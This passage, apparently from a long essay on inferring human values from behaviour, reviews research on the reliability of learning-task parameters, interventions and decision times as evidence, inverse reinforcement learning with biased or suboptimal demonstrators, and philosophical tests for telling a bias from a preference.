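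People tend to press when they could win points and hold back when they could lose them, even when this is the wrong response. Psychologists call this Pavlovian bias, and the model represents it with an approach bias and an avoidance bias. The model also has learning rates, a lapse rate, and sensitivities to reward and punishment that determine how strictly the player's choices follow what they have learned.

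In the first session, players responded correctly 85% of the time. Three days later, most were close to perfect. Their estimated sensitivities to reward and punishment had almost tripled, while the biases had shrunk. Taken literally, the estimates imply that players came to care nearly three times as much about both winning and losing points.

It is much more likely that they had worked out how to play. The points were worth the same as before, and people's ratings of mood and anxiety had barely changed. The original game also had a pattern that players could exploit. For each color of light, each set of four robots contained one that needed repair and one that didn't, so finding the right response to one revealed the right response to the other. Several players' comments suggested that they had used this pattern. A player who has deduced the answer can stick to it and ignore the 20% of outcomes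 that are misleading. The model has no term for deduction, so it can represent this behavior as high sensitivity and slow learning. The estimated learning rate for rewards did fall.

Because the model has no separate inverse temperature, more consistent play alone would raise the sensitivities it estimates. If patients with anhedonia had received a new drug between the two sessions, a researcher without a control group might have credited the drug with a very large increase in the patients' interest in reward.

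Parameters can look highly reliable even as their average level nearly triples. People stayed in nearly the same order from session to session, with rank correlations of 0.90 for reward sensitivity and 0.97 for punishment sensitivity. The ICCs were also high, at 0.87 and 0.96, because Zorowitz and colleagues calculated them after removing the change in the group's average.

To make the trick useless, Zorowitz and colleagues redesigned the game. Players now met 24 robots instead of 8, each for only 8 to 12 turns, and a set of four no longer had to include one of each type. A new group of 110 people played this version three times over two weeks:

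| Parameter | Rank correlation between sessions, original game | Redesigned game |
|---|---|---|
| Reward sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Punishment sensitivity | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Learning rate for rewards | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Learning rate for punishments | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Approach bias | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Avoidance bias | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The parameters with the worst reliability improved most. One reason is that players no longer came close to perfect scores, which had left little room for them to differ. The sensitivities still rose with practice, but much less than before. The redesign also changed the colors and the timing, so removing the trick may not explain all of the improvement. Whether the reliability of the avoidance bias improved depends on the statistic, since its ICC was 0.69 in both versions.

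Skill is harder to separate from values in tasks that have no right answer. Schurr and colleagues found that over 12 weeks, people became more patient, more willing to take risks and more consistent in their choices. They describe these trends as practice effects, but their model treats any change in one direction that slows over time as a practice effect. A real, gradual change in someone's patience would look the same.

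Repeated testing can also expose a wrong assumption about what people find rewarding. In one of Schurr and colleagues' seven tasks, a game similar to the one with the robots, sometimes the best players could do was avoid a loss and get a neutral outcome. The standard model gives neutral outcomes a value of zero. It fitted the first session adequately, so a study with a single session would probably have missed the problem, but it couldn't explain how well people later learned to avoid losses. The model fitted better when the researchers assumed that people experience a neutral outcome as a reward if they might have lost and as a punishment if they might have won.

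### The same name in different tasks

A parameter may be stable over time and still describe only how someone plays one game. Pike and colleagues therefore also checked whether parameters with similar roles agreed across tasks, and found that they generally didn't. The exceptions were parameters that resemble the inverse temperature, such as those from the four-door task and the task with steady and variable slot machines. The correlation between those two had a strength of 0.23, or 0.35 when the researchers estimated it in a joint model. Even at 0.35, how consistently someone chooses in one task accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other.

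Carelessness could explain some of this agreement, since someone who rushes through an online session will choose more randomly in every task. Schurr and colleagues point out that practice can also produce misleading correlations across tasks, because unrelated parameters may all change as people gain experience.

Pike and colleagues then looked for groups of related parameters. In the first session's data, they found four groups, one of which consisted largely of inverse temperatures. But in the retest data, grouping the parameters by task fitted better than this arrangement. On an index of fit for which researchers usually want at least 0.90, grouping by task scored 0.70 and grouping by type of parameter scored 0.58. Neither arrangement fits the data well, but the comparison suggests that the parameters reflect the task more than any general trait.

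The evidence is weakest for learning rates. Only two of the five winning models contained any, and one of those was for the dots task, which had poor reliability. The study therefore can't rule out that people have a general learning speed that better tasks would reveal.

These results are a problem for anyone who wants to infer a person's values in one setting from rationality parameters measured in another. Ghosal and colleagues' method of estimating β from an assigned goal may work when the person pursues their own goals in a nearly identical situation. But Pike and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that a β estimated from a slot-machine game would help interpret someone's choice of job.

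The parameters also had little connection with symptoms. People with more anxiety and low mood had slightly lower reward sensitivity in the digit-sorting task, with a correlation of −0.10. People with less motivation and interest had slightly lower reward sensitivity in the dots task, also at −0.10, but this link disappeared when the researchers estimated it inside the model. Neither result held up with an alternative questionnaire, and the researchers hadn't corrected either one for the number of tests. When they then compared every parameter with every symptom score, no link remained significant after correction.

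Measurement error weakens such correlations, but probably not enough to hide a strong link here. If a parameter's reliability is 0.43 and a questionnaire's is 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.10 implies a true one of about 0.16. Pike and colleagues suggest that the results may also be weak because few people in their sample had severe symptoms, and because a questionnaire covers weeks or years of someone's life, whereas each task took at most half an hour.

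### Stable mistakes and real changes

High reliability can't show that a model has correctly divided behavior into values and errors. If the apple eater's choices stay the same all year, an observer who assumes a positive β will infer the same preference for apples every month, and one who assumes a negative β will infer an equally stable preference for cake. Across a group of people, reversing the sign of everyone's estimated values leaves P, S and E unchanged, so the ICC stays the same.

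Less extreme mistakes can be just as stable. If a player has a lasting habit of repeating choices, fitting a model with no term for habit can wrongly indicate a positivity bias in every session. Agreement across tasks is a somewhat stronger test, since a mistake that depends on the details of one task is unlikely to recur in another. But an observer who makes the same wrong assumption in every task can still get consistent but wrong answers.

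Low reliability doesn't show that a model is wrong, because people's wants and ways of choosing change. A measure of how much someone wants cake should change between before and after lunch, so a perfectly stable result would be a reason to distrust it. Benrimoh, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Barriers and solutions to the adoption of translational tools for computational psychiatry*, note that researchers don't yet know which parameters should stay fixed and which should fluctuate, or how quickly.

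If the changes in parameters are real, they should correlate with something else that researchers can measure. Schaaf and colleagues found some evidence of this in the picture task, where people learned faster from losses when they felt more stressed and more slowly when they felt happier, but they found no such link in the reversal task. In Schurr and colleagues' study, mood was related to only 3 of the 19 parameters, all of which concerned how randomly people chose. In a better mood, people chose more randomly between immediate and delayed rewards but made fewer random responses in the go/no-go game. Mood accounted for only a small part of the variation in these parameters. Much of the rest is unexplained and could come from estimation error or from unrecorded changes in the participants.

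## Evidence that can separate tied explanations

Varying the delays, environment or uncertainty a person faces can break some ties, as Tom's tests and the doctor's borderline patients showed. Observers can also intervene, ask questions, measure how long people take to decide, or examine the decision-maker's internal workings. Each of these methods breaks some ties but requires a new assumption about the person.

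### Forcing a losing streak

Suppose someone using a film app keeps choosing thrillers. They may like thrillers best, or they may have decided early on that thrillers are good and explained away every bad one since. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer who sees only the choices can tell a biased user from an unbiased one.

In the model, each option is a slot machine, and a win could stand for an enjoyable film. The user learns each machine's odds by Bayes' rule. Before each choice, the user draws a random guess of each machine's odds from their current beliefs and plays the machine with the highest guess, which is called Thompson sampling. A biased user follows the same steps but misperceives some outcomes.

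The simplest bias is static, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the user believes. The user perceives a share u of wins as wins, but also a share v of losses as wins. A machine that pays out with probability μ then seems to pay out with probability

ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

If u is 0.9 and v is 0.2, machines that pay out 80% and 20% of the time seem to pay out 76% and 34% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user acts exactly like an unbiased user whose machines really do pay out at those rates. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they have the same probability of choosing each machine. Whichever machine they choose, they have the same probability of recording a win. After the same choice and recorded outcome, they again have the same beliefs. The same argument applies to every later round, so each sequence of choices is as likely from one user as from the other.

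A static bias can even reverse a user's choices. With a u of 0.3 and a v of 0.8, the same two machines seem to pay out 40% and 70% of the time, so the user comes to favor the worse one. An observer who knew the true odds could detect the bias. But if a win means enjoying a film, the true odds are the user's tastes, which the observer is trying to infer.

Confirmation bias does depend on what the user believes. In the model, the user notices every win, but the chance of noticing a loss is at most

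C × (1 − expected payout rate)^p

where C is positive and p is greater than 1, so losses become harder to notice as the user grows more confident. Such a user can get stuck. In one set of simulations, users began with too high an opinion of a machine that paid out 50% of the time, and 1,824 of 4,000 settled on it, even though another machine paid out 80% of the time.

The observer detects this bias by making a machine that the user already trusts lose repeatedly. Suppose the user's beliefs are equivalent to a record of five wins and one loss, so they expect the machine to pay out 83% of the time. After 16 forced losses, an unbiased user's record is five wins and 17 losses, and they expect a payout 23% of the time. A user who perceives every loss as a win has a record of 21 wins and one loss, and expects a payout 95% of the time. The unbiased user will probably switch to another machine, while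 the biased user will almost certainly stay.

In simulations, forcing users to keep playing the machine and lose 16 times changed their behavior enough for an observer to classify about 95% of them correctly. A gentler version of the test let users choose freely and forced a loss only when they picked that machine. It needed 27 rounds, but unbiased users suffered about 40% fewer forced losses because they soon left the machine. Both versions were simulated with an extreme bias, under which the user would at first notice only about one loss in 3,600. Weaker biases are harder to detect.

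Forced losses don't reveal every bias. Suppose a user overlooks half of all wins but never mistakes a loss for a win (v = 0). Forced losses can't distinguish this user from an unbiased one, because both perceive them the same way. Forcing wins should separate the two, since only the biased user would overlook some, but Biechy and colleagues analyze only forced losses. If v is above 0, forced losses do affect the two users differently. But it remains an open question which interventions would reliably identify the bias, and whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices without intervening.

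The test also assumes that the observer controls everything the user cares about. Someone who likes a machine's music, or who plays the machine out of habit, might also stay through 16 losses, and the observer would wrongly diagnose confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues list habits and changing goals among the things their model leaves out, and they haven't tried the test on people.

Forcing losses on people would be hard to justify in practice. Biechy and colleagues expect 16 failures in a row to frustrate users and destroy their trust, and they argue that designers should never fabricate outcomes. The test would also leave an unbiased user falsely believing that a good machine pays out only 23% of the time. Biechy and colleagues suggest instead showing real counterevidence to people who have agreed to take part, when little is at stake.

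An intervention can also change the behavior it is supposed to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss machine learning systems that show people manipulative ads and conclude from their purchases that they like the products. Someone who buys a gadget only after seeing such an ad may be rational throughout and value the gadget once they have seen the ad. Or they may never value it, and the ad may have disrupted their planning. Both explanations fit what the person does with and without the ad.

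### Learning the planner from known goals

If an observer already knows what someone wants in some tasks, that person's behavior in those tasks can show how they plan. In grid-world experiments, Shah and colleagues tried to use this idea to learn the whole planner, including biases that nobody had thought to describe. Ghosal and colleagues later used it to estimate a single number, β.

One approach is to assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out reversed values, so the approach also assumes either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

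When some rewards are known, the researchers first train a neural network to predict an agent's moves in 7,000 small grid worlds, given the rewards in each. They then keep this learned planner fixed and search for the rewards that best explain the agent's moves in 1,000 other grids. When no rewards are known, they use the network that starts out imitating optimal agents.

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated agent. Six of them were optimal, shortsighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, or hyperbolic discounters of the naive or sophisticated type. The other six were noisy versions of these. The score is again the share of the maximum reward earned:

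| Method | Average score over 12 kinds of agent |
|---|---|
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Network that starts from optimal planning and adapts | 86.4% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Exact planning algorithm that assumes near-optimal choice | 71.9% |
| Network that assumes perfect optimization | 67.0% |

Learning the planner therefore worked better on average than assuming one. Shah and colleagues were nevertheless discouraged, because they found that a neural network's planning errors hurt its performance more than adapting to biases helped. This was true for some agents without noise. For naive discounters, the exact algorithm scored 96.1% despite assuming the wrong kind of planner, while the network that learned from known rewards scored 91.1%. But real people's choices are noisy, and the exact algorithm performs poorly on noisy choices,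 as its earlier score of 8.7% showed.

Knowing the rewards in 7,000 grids improved the average score by only about three percentage points over assuming that agents are close to optimal. If people usually act sensibly, that assumption may help almost as much as a lot of extra data. But the two networks had different starting points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the rewards.

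Both methods depend on people planning the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. Pike and colleagues found poor agreement between tasks, which supports this concern.

Assuming a specific bias can be worse. In an example from the paper, a student expects writing to take two weeks and starts a month before the deadline, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

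### Limits on how badly people do

More recent work avoids modeling the planner in detail. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only a limit on how far each person's behavior falls short of the best possible.

Suppose Ann always drives home by the highway and Bo always drives past the park. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and someone who knows them both guarantees that each route's reward is within 0.1 of the best route's. The observer can rule out any reward function that gives the highway and park routes rewards more than 0.1 apart, or that gives a third route a reward more than 0.1 higher than either. This holds whether Ann and Bo err through habit, haste or bad planning.

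Data from each additional person can rule out possible reward functions but never add any. Kim and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, the set can shrink to only the reward functions that make the truly best behavior optimal, even if nobody in the data behaves that way. Roughly, these conditions are that the people's different strengths together cover enough of the task, and that the declared limits are tight but still true.

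A test of this used a grid world with 20 portals and simulated people who each knew how to use only one portal. It measured how far the truly best route fell short of optimal under the inferred rewards. As the number of people rose from one to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including their shared mistakes.

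The results depend heavily on the declared limits, but knowing that someone is within 0.1 of the best requires already knowing a good deal about what counts as best. In the experiments, the researchers had designed the rewards themselves. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance, but a limit that is too tight can exclude the true rewards. The method also assumes that everyone shares the same reward function. If Ann hates the park and Bo loves it, combining their data would make both appear nearly indifferent.

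Even with correct limits, a reward function that values everything equally remains a trivial solution, because it makes all behavior optimal. Kim and colleagues exclude it by choosing the reward function under which the observed people most outperform a deliberately poor policy, such as acting at random. This adds the assumption that the people do better than that policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume instead that people's mistakes fade as they learn. In the weaker version of this assumption, the person's average regret shrinks toward zero. An observer can then guess that the person's latest choice is the best one. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an observer who follows this guess loses at most 1 more in total than the person loses through mistakes.

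But the observer can't count on learning anything else. Someone who takes an apple every day has no regret whether they value only apples or value all food equally. The observer can learn how much the person values the other options only if the person keeps choosing them sometimes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also study learners whose behavior approaches the softmax rule with a known β. The observer can convert these learners' choice frequencies into value differences. The observer's average error also shrinks toward zero if the learner's estimates improve fast enough and no option becomes too rare. The researchers conjecture similar guarantees for predicting the learner's choice probabilities but haven't proved them.

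The users who got stuck on the 50% machine violate both versions of the assumption, because they never correct their mistake. An observer who expected them to learn would conclude that they liked that machine best.

### Unimportant or unattended

A person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table may keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances. They may not care how close the cup comes to the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, propose that the robot ask the person.

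One extension of the softmax rule gives each feature of the task, such as distance from the laptop, its own β to represent attention. Only the product of attention and importance affects the demonstrations. An importance of 2 with attention of 0 gives the same product, 0, as an importance of 0 with attention of 1. If the robot can raise the person's attention to 1, the products become 2 and 0, and new demonstrations will differ in the two cases.

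The robot decides what to ask about by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations and comparing this variation with simulations in which an agent either pursues or ignores the feature. If the variation is closer to that of an agent ignoring the feature, the robot tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle that feature, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. A person who cares about this distance should then keep it more consistent, while one who doesn't should vary it as before.

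In simulations with a single neglected feature, these targeted requests recovered the rewards better than requests about random features did. Merker and colleagues then tested the explanations on 12 people who guided a real robot arm. Sometimes the robot just asked for more demonstrations, sometimes it first showed what it had learned, and sometimes it named the neglected feature. They measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's choice of movements, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best movements available:

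| What the robot did before the new demonstrations | Average change |
|---|---|
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |
| Showed what it had learned | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

Naming the feature was clearly better than the alternatives, but the improvement was only about 2% of the range. Part of that improvement came from the robot giving the new demonstrations more weight on the feature it had named, because it could assume that people had paid attention to that feature.

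The study didn't test whether the robot can recognize when a person doesn't care about a feature. The researchers told participants that all four features mattered and reminded them before each condition, so the neglected feature was always one they were supposed to care about. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study didn't test its method of detecting neglect on real people.

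Asking assumes that the question directs a person's attention without changing what they want. But a question about the laptop may suggest that a considerate person would avoid it, and someone who didn't care might start keeping their distance to be polite. The robot would then infer a preference that its question had created. The robot also needs some idea of what people value before it can ask. In some simulations, Merker and colleagues had a language model remove features that a typical person wouldn't consider relevant, which would keep the robot from asking about an unusual preference.

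### How long a decision takes

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better, so decision times can provide information that choice frequencies can't. If everyone in a group always takes the apple, those who decide faster probably prefer it more strongly. Experimenters have ranked people this way and successfully predicted their choices in other problems.

Times can also partly break the tie between β and the value difference. Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two thresholds. The evidence drifts toward the better option at an average speed s, which is higher when the option is much better. The distance a to each threshold represents caution. With the noise set to a standard level,

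P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × a × s))

average decision time = (a / s) × tanh(a × s)

The choice probability depends only on the product of a and s, which is 0.5 for someone who takes the apple 73% of the time. The average decision time also depends on the individual values of a and s. Someone with a fairly strong preference who decides hastily (s = 1, a = 0.5) takes 0.23 seconds on average, while someone with a weaker preference who decides with more care (s = 0.5, a = 1) takes 0.92 seconds. Timing the apple eater's decisions would therefore show which of these descriptions fits.

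The choices and times still don't reveal a unit of value, because doubling s, a and the noise together would change neither. An observer therefore couldn't tell whether Ana or Ben would gain more from the concert ticket.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, work out what decision times reveal without assuming a particular form of noise. In their model, the difference in value between two options varies from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever option is better at that moment, and decides faster when the difference is larger. The person's underlying preference is for the option that is better on average.

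Under these assumptions, people can usually choose the option they like less on average. Suppose someone picks tea on 60 mornings out of 100, when tea is better by 1, and coffee on the other 40, when coffee is better by 3. They pick tea more often, but coffee is better by 0.6 on average. An observer could see signs of this in the decision times, because the fastest choices would all be for coffee.

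The choices reveal a preference for tea if the person picked tea at least as often as coffee among the choices made within one second, within two seconds, and within every other time limit. Tea then has a large advantage at least as often as coffee has an equally large one, so coffee can't be better on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that standard random utility models in economics and standard drift-diffusion models always produce data that pass this test. Researchers who accept one of those models can therefore infer which option a person prefers from choice frequencies alone.

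If the variation is symmetric around its average, decision times can also reveal which of two options a person prefers, even if the observer has never seen them choose between the two. Suppose someone takes an apple over cake 75% of the time and a pear over cake 80% of the time. The frequencies suggest that they like pears more than apples, but the apple's advantage over cake may be larger on average and vary more.

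The apple's average advantage over cake is m. The advantage is below 0 on the 25% of occasions when the person takes cake. By symmetry, it is above 2m on another 25% of occasions, which are the fastest third of the apple choices. The slowest choice in that third therefore shows how long the person takes when the advantage is 2m. The same reasoning applies to the fastest quarter of the pear choices. If the slowest choice takes 0.9 seconds in the apple group and 1.1 seconds in the pear group, the apple has the larger average advantage over cake, because larger advantages lead to faster choices. The person therefore prefers apples to pears.

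In general, if the person picks an option with probability p, the cutoff falls after the fastest (1 − p)/p of those choices. *Time will tell* shows that comparing average or median times isn't a valid substitute. If the variation also has the same distribution for every pair of options, researchers can predict how often the person would pick the apple over the pear. The paper reports that such predictions were remarkably accurate.

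*Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) extends the approach to comparing groups in surveys. Its method uses response times to indicate when a standard analysis of the answers may be inadequate. It also estimates response bias, so researchers can correct for systematic distortions in the answers.

All of these methods assume that decisions are fast because one option is much better, but habit can also make decisions fast. Someone who grabs the same cereal every morning without thinking would seem to have a strong preference for it. Decision times also can't rule out reversed values, since someone who reliably picked the worse option might also decide quickly when the difference was large.

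### Inside the poker player

Armstrong and Mindermann return to Alice, who called Bob's bet with a full house, to ask whether an observer could learn her motive from how she decides. They write two short algorithms for her. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below 50%. She calls in this hand under both, but she seems to want the money under the first and Bob to win under the second.

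Reading the algorithm could therefore break a tie that her call can't, but only if the observer knows what its parts represent. Suppose the observer sees that Alice's brain computes a number from her cards and that she calls when the number is high. If the number is her estimated chance of winning, she wants to win. If it is her estimated chance of losing, she wants to lose and is badly mistaken about which hands are strong. The computation is the same in both cases, and a brain lacks the variable names that might settle the question in a program.

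The LessWrong post *Learning human preferences* describes this as a difference between two levels of knowledge. An observer with "white-box" knowledge can see every step of an agent's algorithm. One with "structured white-box" knowledge also knows which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. The post argues that seeing every step doesn't determine how to label the parts. For example, beliefs and preferences may both change in response to observations, and both may feed into the part that selects actions. A diagram of the algorithm would then be just as plausible with those two labels swapped.

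The observer can also draw the boundaries in different places. If nearly the whole algorithm counts as the part that selects actions, the result is almost the same as Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner. If nearly all of it counts as preferences, the result is the greedy planner. A simplicity rule may favor these extremes, because specifying where three substantial parts begin and end takes extra information.

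The post's remedy is to add assumptions about beliefs and preferences. For instance, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and a red face and shouting should indicate anger. Enough such assumptions might leave few possible labelings. At best, a handful of them would be enough for a machine to work out the rest of human psychology, but preferences, beliefs and biases may be so entangled in the brain that even a long list of examples wouldn't separate them.

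One commenter doubts that the labels are as arbitrary as the post suggests. When hockey teams switch ends after the first period, an observer who separates what a team wants from how it plays needs to change only which goal the team is attacking, while one who doesn't must describe the team's play all over again. This is a good reason to expect any observer, human or not, to find some division between goals and planning useful. The post's author replies that a division that seems simple to people may not be simple for a machine that lacks their understanding of minds, and that only experiments can settle the matter. Another commenter suggests that preferences may be a summary that observers calculate from many parts of the algorithm, in which case no search would find a component to label.

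Some labels are easier to check than others. An observer could deal Alice thousands of hands and see whether the number in her head rises and falls with her real chance of winning. If it did, that would be good evidence that the number represents her chance of winning, and would rule out the explanation that she misjudges her cards. It still wouldn't prove that she wants the money. If Alice wanted to lose, but reliably picked the action she expected to be less likely to achieve that, she would compute the same number and make the same call.

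## What makes a pattern a bias rather than a value

Even if a model predicted a person's every choice and an observer knew all its parameters, the observer would still have to decide which parameters describe values. Suppose someone turns down a coin flip that would win them $150 or lose them $100. In the model, each dollar lost counts twice, so the flip is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25 and the person refuses it. If the doubling belongs in the reward function, the person minds losses twice as much as they value gains, and refusing was right. If it belongs in the planner, the person cares equally about dollars won and lost, and refusing cost them $25 on average.

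Other parameters are just as hard to classify. Impatience may be a genuine preference for the present or a failure to give the future enough weight. The low reward sensitivity that some studies link to anhedonia may be a change in what someone values or an obstacle to pursuing what they still value. For any reward function and any policy, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, so behavior alone can't justify calling a parameter a value or a bias.

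### Three reasons to pay more for chocolate

*Three anchorings*, a blog post by Armstrong, compares three situations in which one detail changes how much people will pay for chocolates. In the first, people think about the last two digits of their social security number before naming a price. In the second, the vendor is either polite or very rude. In the third, the chocolates taste either delicious or disgusting.

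A model could represent all three effects with the same kind of parameter. Yet Armstrong expects nearly everyone to call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of taste a preference, while he expects people to disagree about the vendor's rudeness. They probably disagree because rudeness can lower the price a customer is willing to pay in different ways. The customer may want to avoid an unpleasant encounter or refuse to reward bad manners, and both look like values. But if irritation makes the customer underestimate the chocolates, that looks like a bias.

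*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) suggests asking what would change if someone else made the choice on the person's behalf. The chocolates taste the same whoever buys them, so taste belongs to the option. The digits affect only the person choosing, so they are a condition of the choice. The rude vendor could be part of the option or a condition of the choice. If a friend buys the chocolates, the person eating them never meets the vendor, but if that person still has to collect the box, the rudeness is part of the experience.

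Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will disagree about which details of a decision count as part of the option. But analysts have to exclude some details, because otherwise no two decisions would involve the same options, and past choices would offer no guidance.

### Four arguments

People can defend the label "bias" with at least four arguments. Each combines a general premise about values with a factual premise about a person, and concludes that the pattern is a bias:

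| Test | General premise | Example of a factual premise |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | People don't value what they would disown after careful thought | A shopper would disown paying more because of her social security number |
| Consistency | A person's values don't rank the same two options in opposite ways | A student would keep a mug rather than take $5, but would take $5 rather than a mug |
| Stated goals | People's sincere statements of their goals describe what they value | Someone says she wants to exercise but always watches television |
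| Mechanism | A choice doesn't express values if the process behind it misfired | A pedestrian looked the wrong way before crossing |

Observation can support the factual premises. The general premises are normative assumptions, and there are serious objections to each.

### Would the person disown it?

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people an incentive to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then offered them lotteries in which they might break those rules. People who broke them could reconsider their choices. Many wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit.

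In *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, Tosun and Navarro-Martinez applied a similar procedure to economic games and concluded that most departures from the supposedly rational choice were preferences. The difference may be that games involve other people, so a player might knowingly give up money to be fair.

Bernheim and Rangel object that a reflective judgment is just another choice, made under its own conditions. Suppose Dana picks fruit on Monday for Tuesday's lunch, but picks cake on Tuesday. If an observer asks her on Monday which choice should count, she is still a day away from the cake, so her answer can't show whether distance in time improves her judgment. The observer could ask her which of her judgments to trust, but would then have to decide whether to trust that answer, and so on without end. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people often overlook their own biases, and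 that even the order of questions can change what they say about their values.

One reply is to trust a reflective judgment only if it stays the same no matter when or how the person is asked. It's hard to imagine anyone ever arguing that their social security number should affect the price of chocolates, but Dana's view of cake may well change by lunchtime. Requiring stability makes the test more reliable, but it doesn't settle whether impatience is a bias or a value, and it assumes that stable judgments are better than unstable ones.

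Anhedonia raises a different problem. A depressed person may hate no longer caring about music and still not care about it. Disowning the pattern then shows that the person wants different values, not that they already have them.

### Are the choices inconsistent?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and said at what prices they would sell it, while others said whether they would rather have a mug or various sums of money. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Loss aversion could explain this, since only the sellers thought of the mug as something to lose.

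Infante and colleagues point out that even if we call this inconsistent, we don't know whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Describing the outcomes differently might also remove the inconsistency. If giving up a mug feels worse than never having had one, the two groups weren't comparing quite the same outcomes. Bernheim and Rangel note that any choice is consistent by itself, so whether an observer finds an inconsistency depends on how many situations they compare.

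Some researchers treat loss aversion as a bias from the start. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal for physicians who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The physician would use the patient's earlier survey answers to estimate how heavily the patient weighs losses, replace that weight with a neutral one, and choose accordingly. If the patient would suffer more from losing an ability than they would benefit from gaining one, the correction would discard part of what they value.

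Bernheim and Rangel rely on the choices that agree. In their terms, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if, in all the situations that count, they never pick y when x is available. A single student who held both valuations of the mug would prefer the mug to $2 and $10 to the mug, whether selling or choosing. At $5, the student would keep a mug they already had but would take the money if choosing between the two, so the criterion doesn't rank the mug and $5.

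They prove that this criterion never ranks options in a circle, and that it approaches the standard economic criterion as the inconsistencies shrink. But it gives no ranking at prices between $3.12 and $7.12. Infante and colleagues call the criterion "rather unhelpful" unless there is also a way to exclude bad choices.

### Does it defeat a stated goal?

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, imagine a woman who bets that she will exercise instead of watching television. She would commit herself to exercise if she could, but when the time comes, she always watches television. Her bets are better evidence than a statement because she loses money on them. As long as she would rather have the money depend on an option she will choose, the bets show that she falsely believes she will exercise.

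If she exercised some of the time, the bet could be a sensible way for her to motivate herself. Köszegi and Rabin say they haven't found a way to measure people's beliefs in such cases.

But even a sincere goal may be the mistake. In another of their examples, a pregnant woman plans to give birth without anesthetics, but asks for them during labor. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she couldn't imagine how bad the pain would be, but her earlier choice is the better guide if she lacked the self-control to carry out her plan. Someone who wanted to help her would need to know which explanation is right to decide whether to hold her to the plan.

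Köszegi and Rabin reply that researchers can look for predictions that distinguish the two explanations. For instance, if the problem is a failure to imagine the pain, women who have given birth before should plan more accurately, unless they have forgotten what it was like. If the problem is self-control, experience might lead them to look for ways to commit themselves to a plan in advance.

Such evidence could show why the woman changed her mind. But we need a further assumption to conclude that the plan represents her values and giving in to the pain doesn't. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would say impatient choices are the ones that reflect our values, because we appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it from a distance.

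### Did the mechanism misfire?

American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, and some are injured or killed, but nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice suspect if the person wrongly perceives what the options are, and a mistake if it also conflicts with choices that aren't suspect. To identify suspect choices, they allow evidence other than the choices themselves, such as an eye examination, a brain scan or a test of what the person knew.

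They apply this idea to addiction. Citing evidence from neuroscience, they argue that repeated drug use causes a brain system that predicts rewards to malfunction around cues associated with the drug. They therefore rely on choices people make away from those cues, such as commitments made in advance.

A process can misfire only relative to some view of what it should do. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) studies choices that look like mistakes but may reflect a rational trade-off between the benefits of information and the time and effort needed to get it. A shopper who overlooks a cheaper brand may have saved time that was worth more than the difference in price.

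Understanding the mechanism also may not show which choice is right. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever time the snack would arrive. Being hungry now seems a poor reason for choosing next week's snack, but knowing this isn't enough to determine whether a worker should get an apple or a Mars bar.

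Bernheim and Rangel can reply that their test concerns only failures to take in or process information about the options. That makes it easier to apply, because an observer can often compare what the person believed with the facts. If someone with anhedonia turns down a concert they would have enjoyed, they have made a forecasting error. If they would have felt nothing there, their forecast was correct and the test finds no mistake. A learning task that measures how strongly rewards influence later choices can't distinguish these cases.

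Bernheim and Rangel treat severe anxiety similarly. When anxiety attacks are unpleasant and also impair a person's decisions, Bernheim and Rangel reject copying the choices of someone without such attacks. They would instead predict what a person with sound judgment would choose if faced with the same unpleasant feelings.

### What a normative assumption adds

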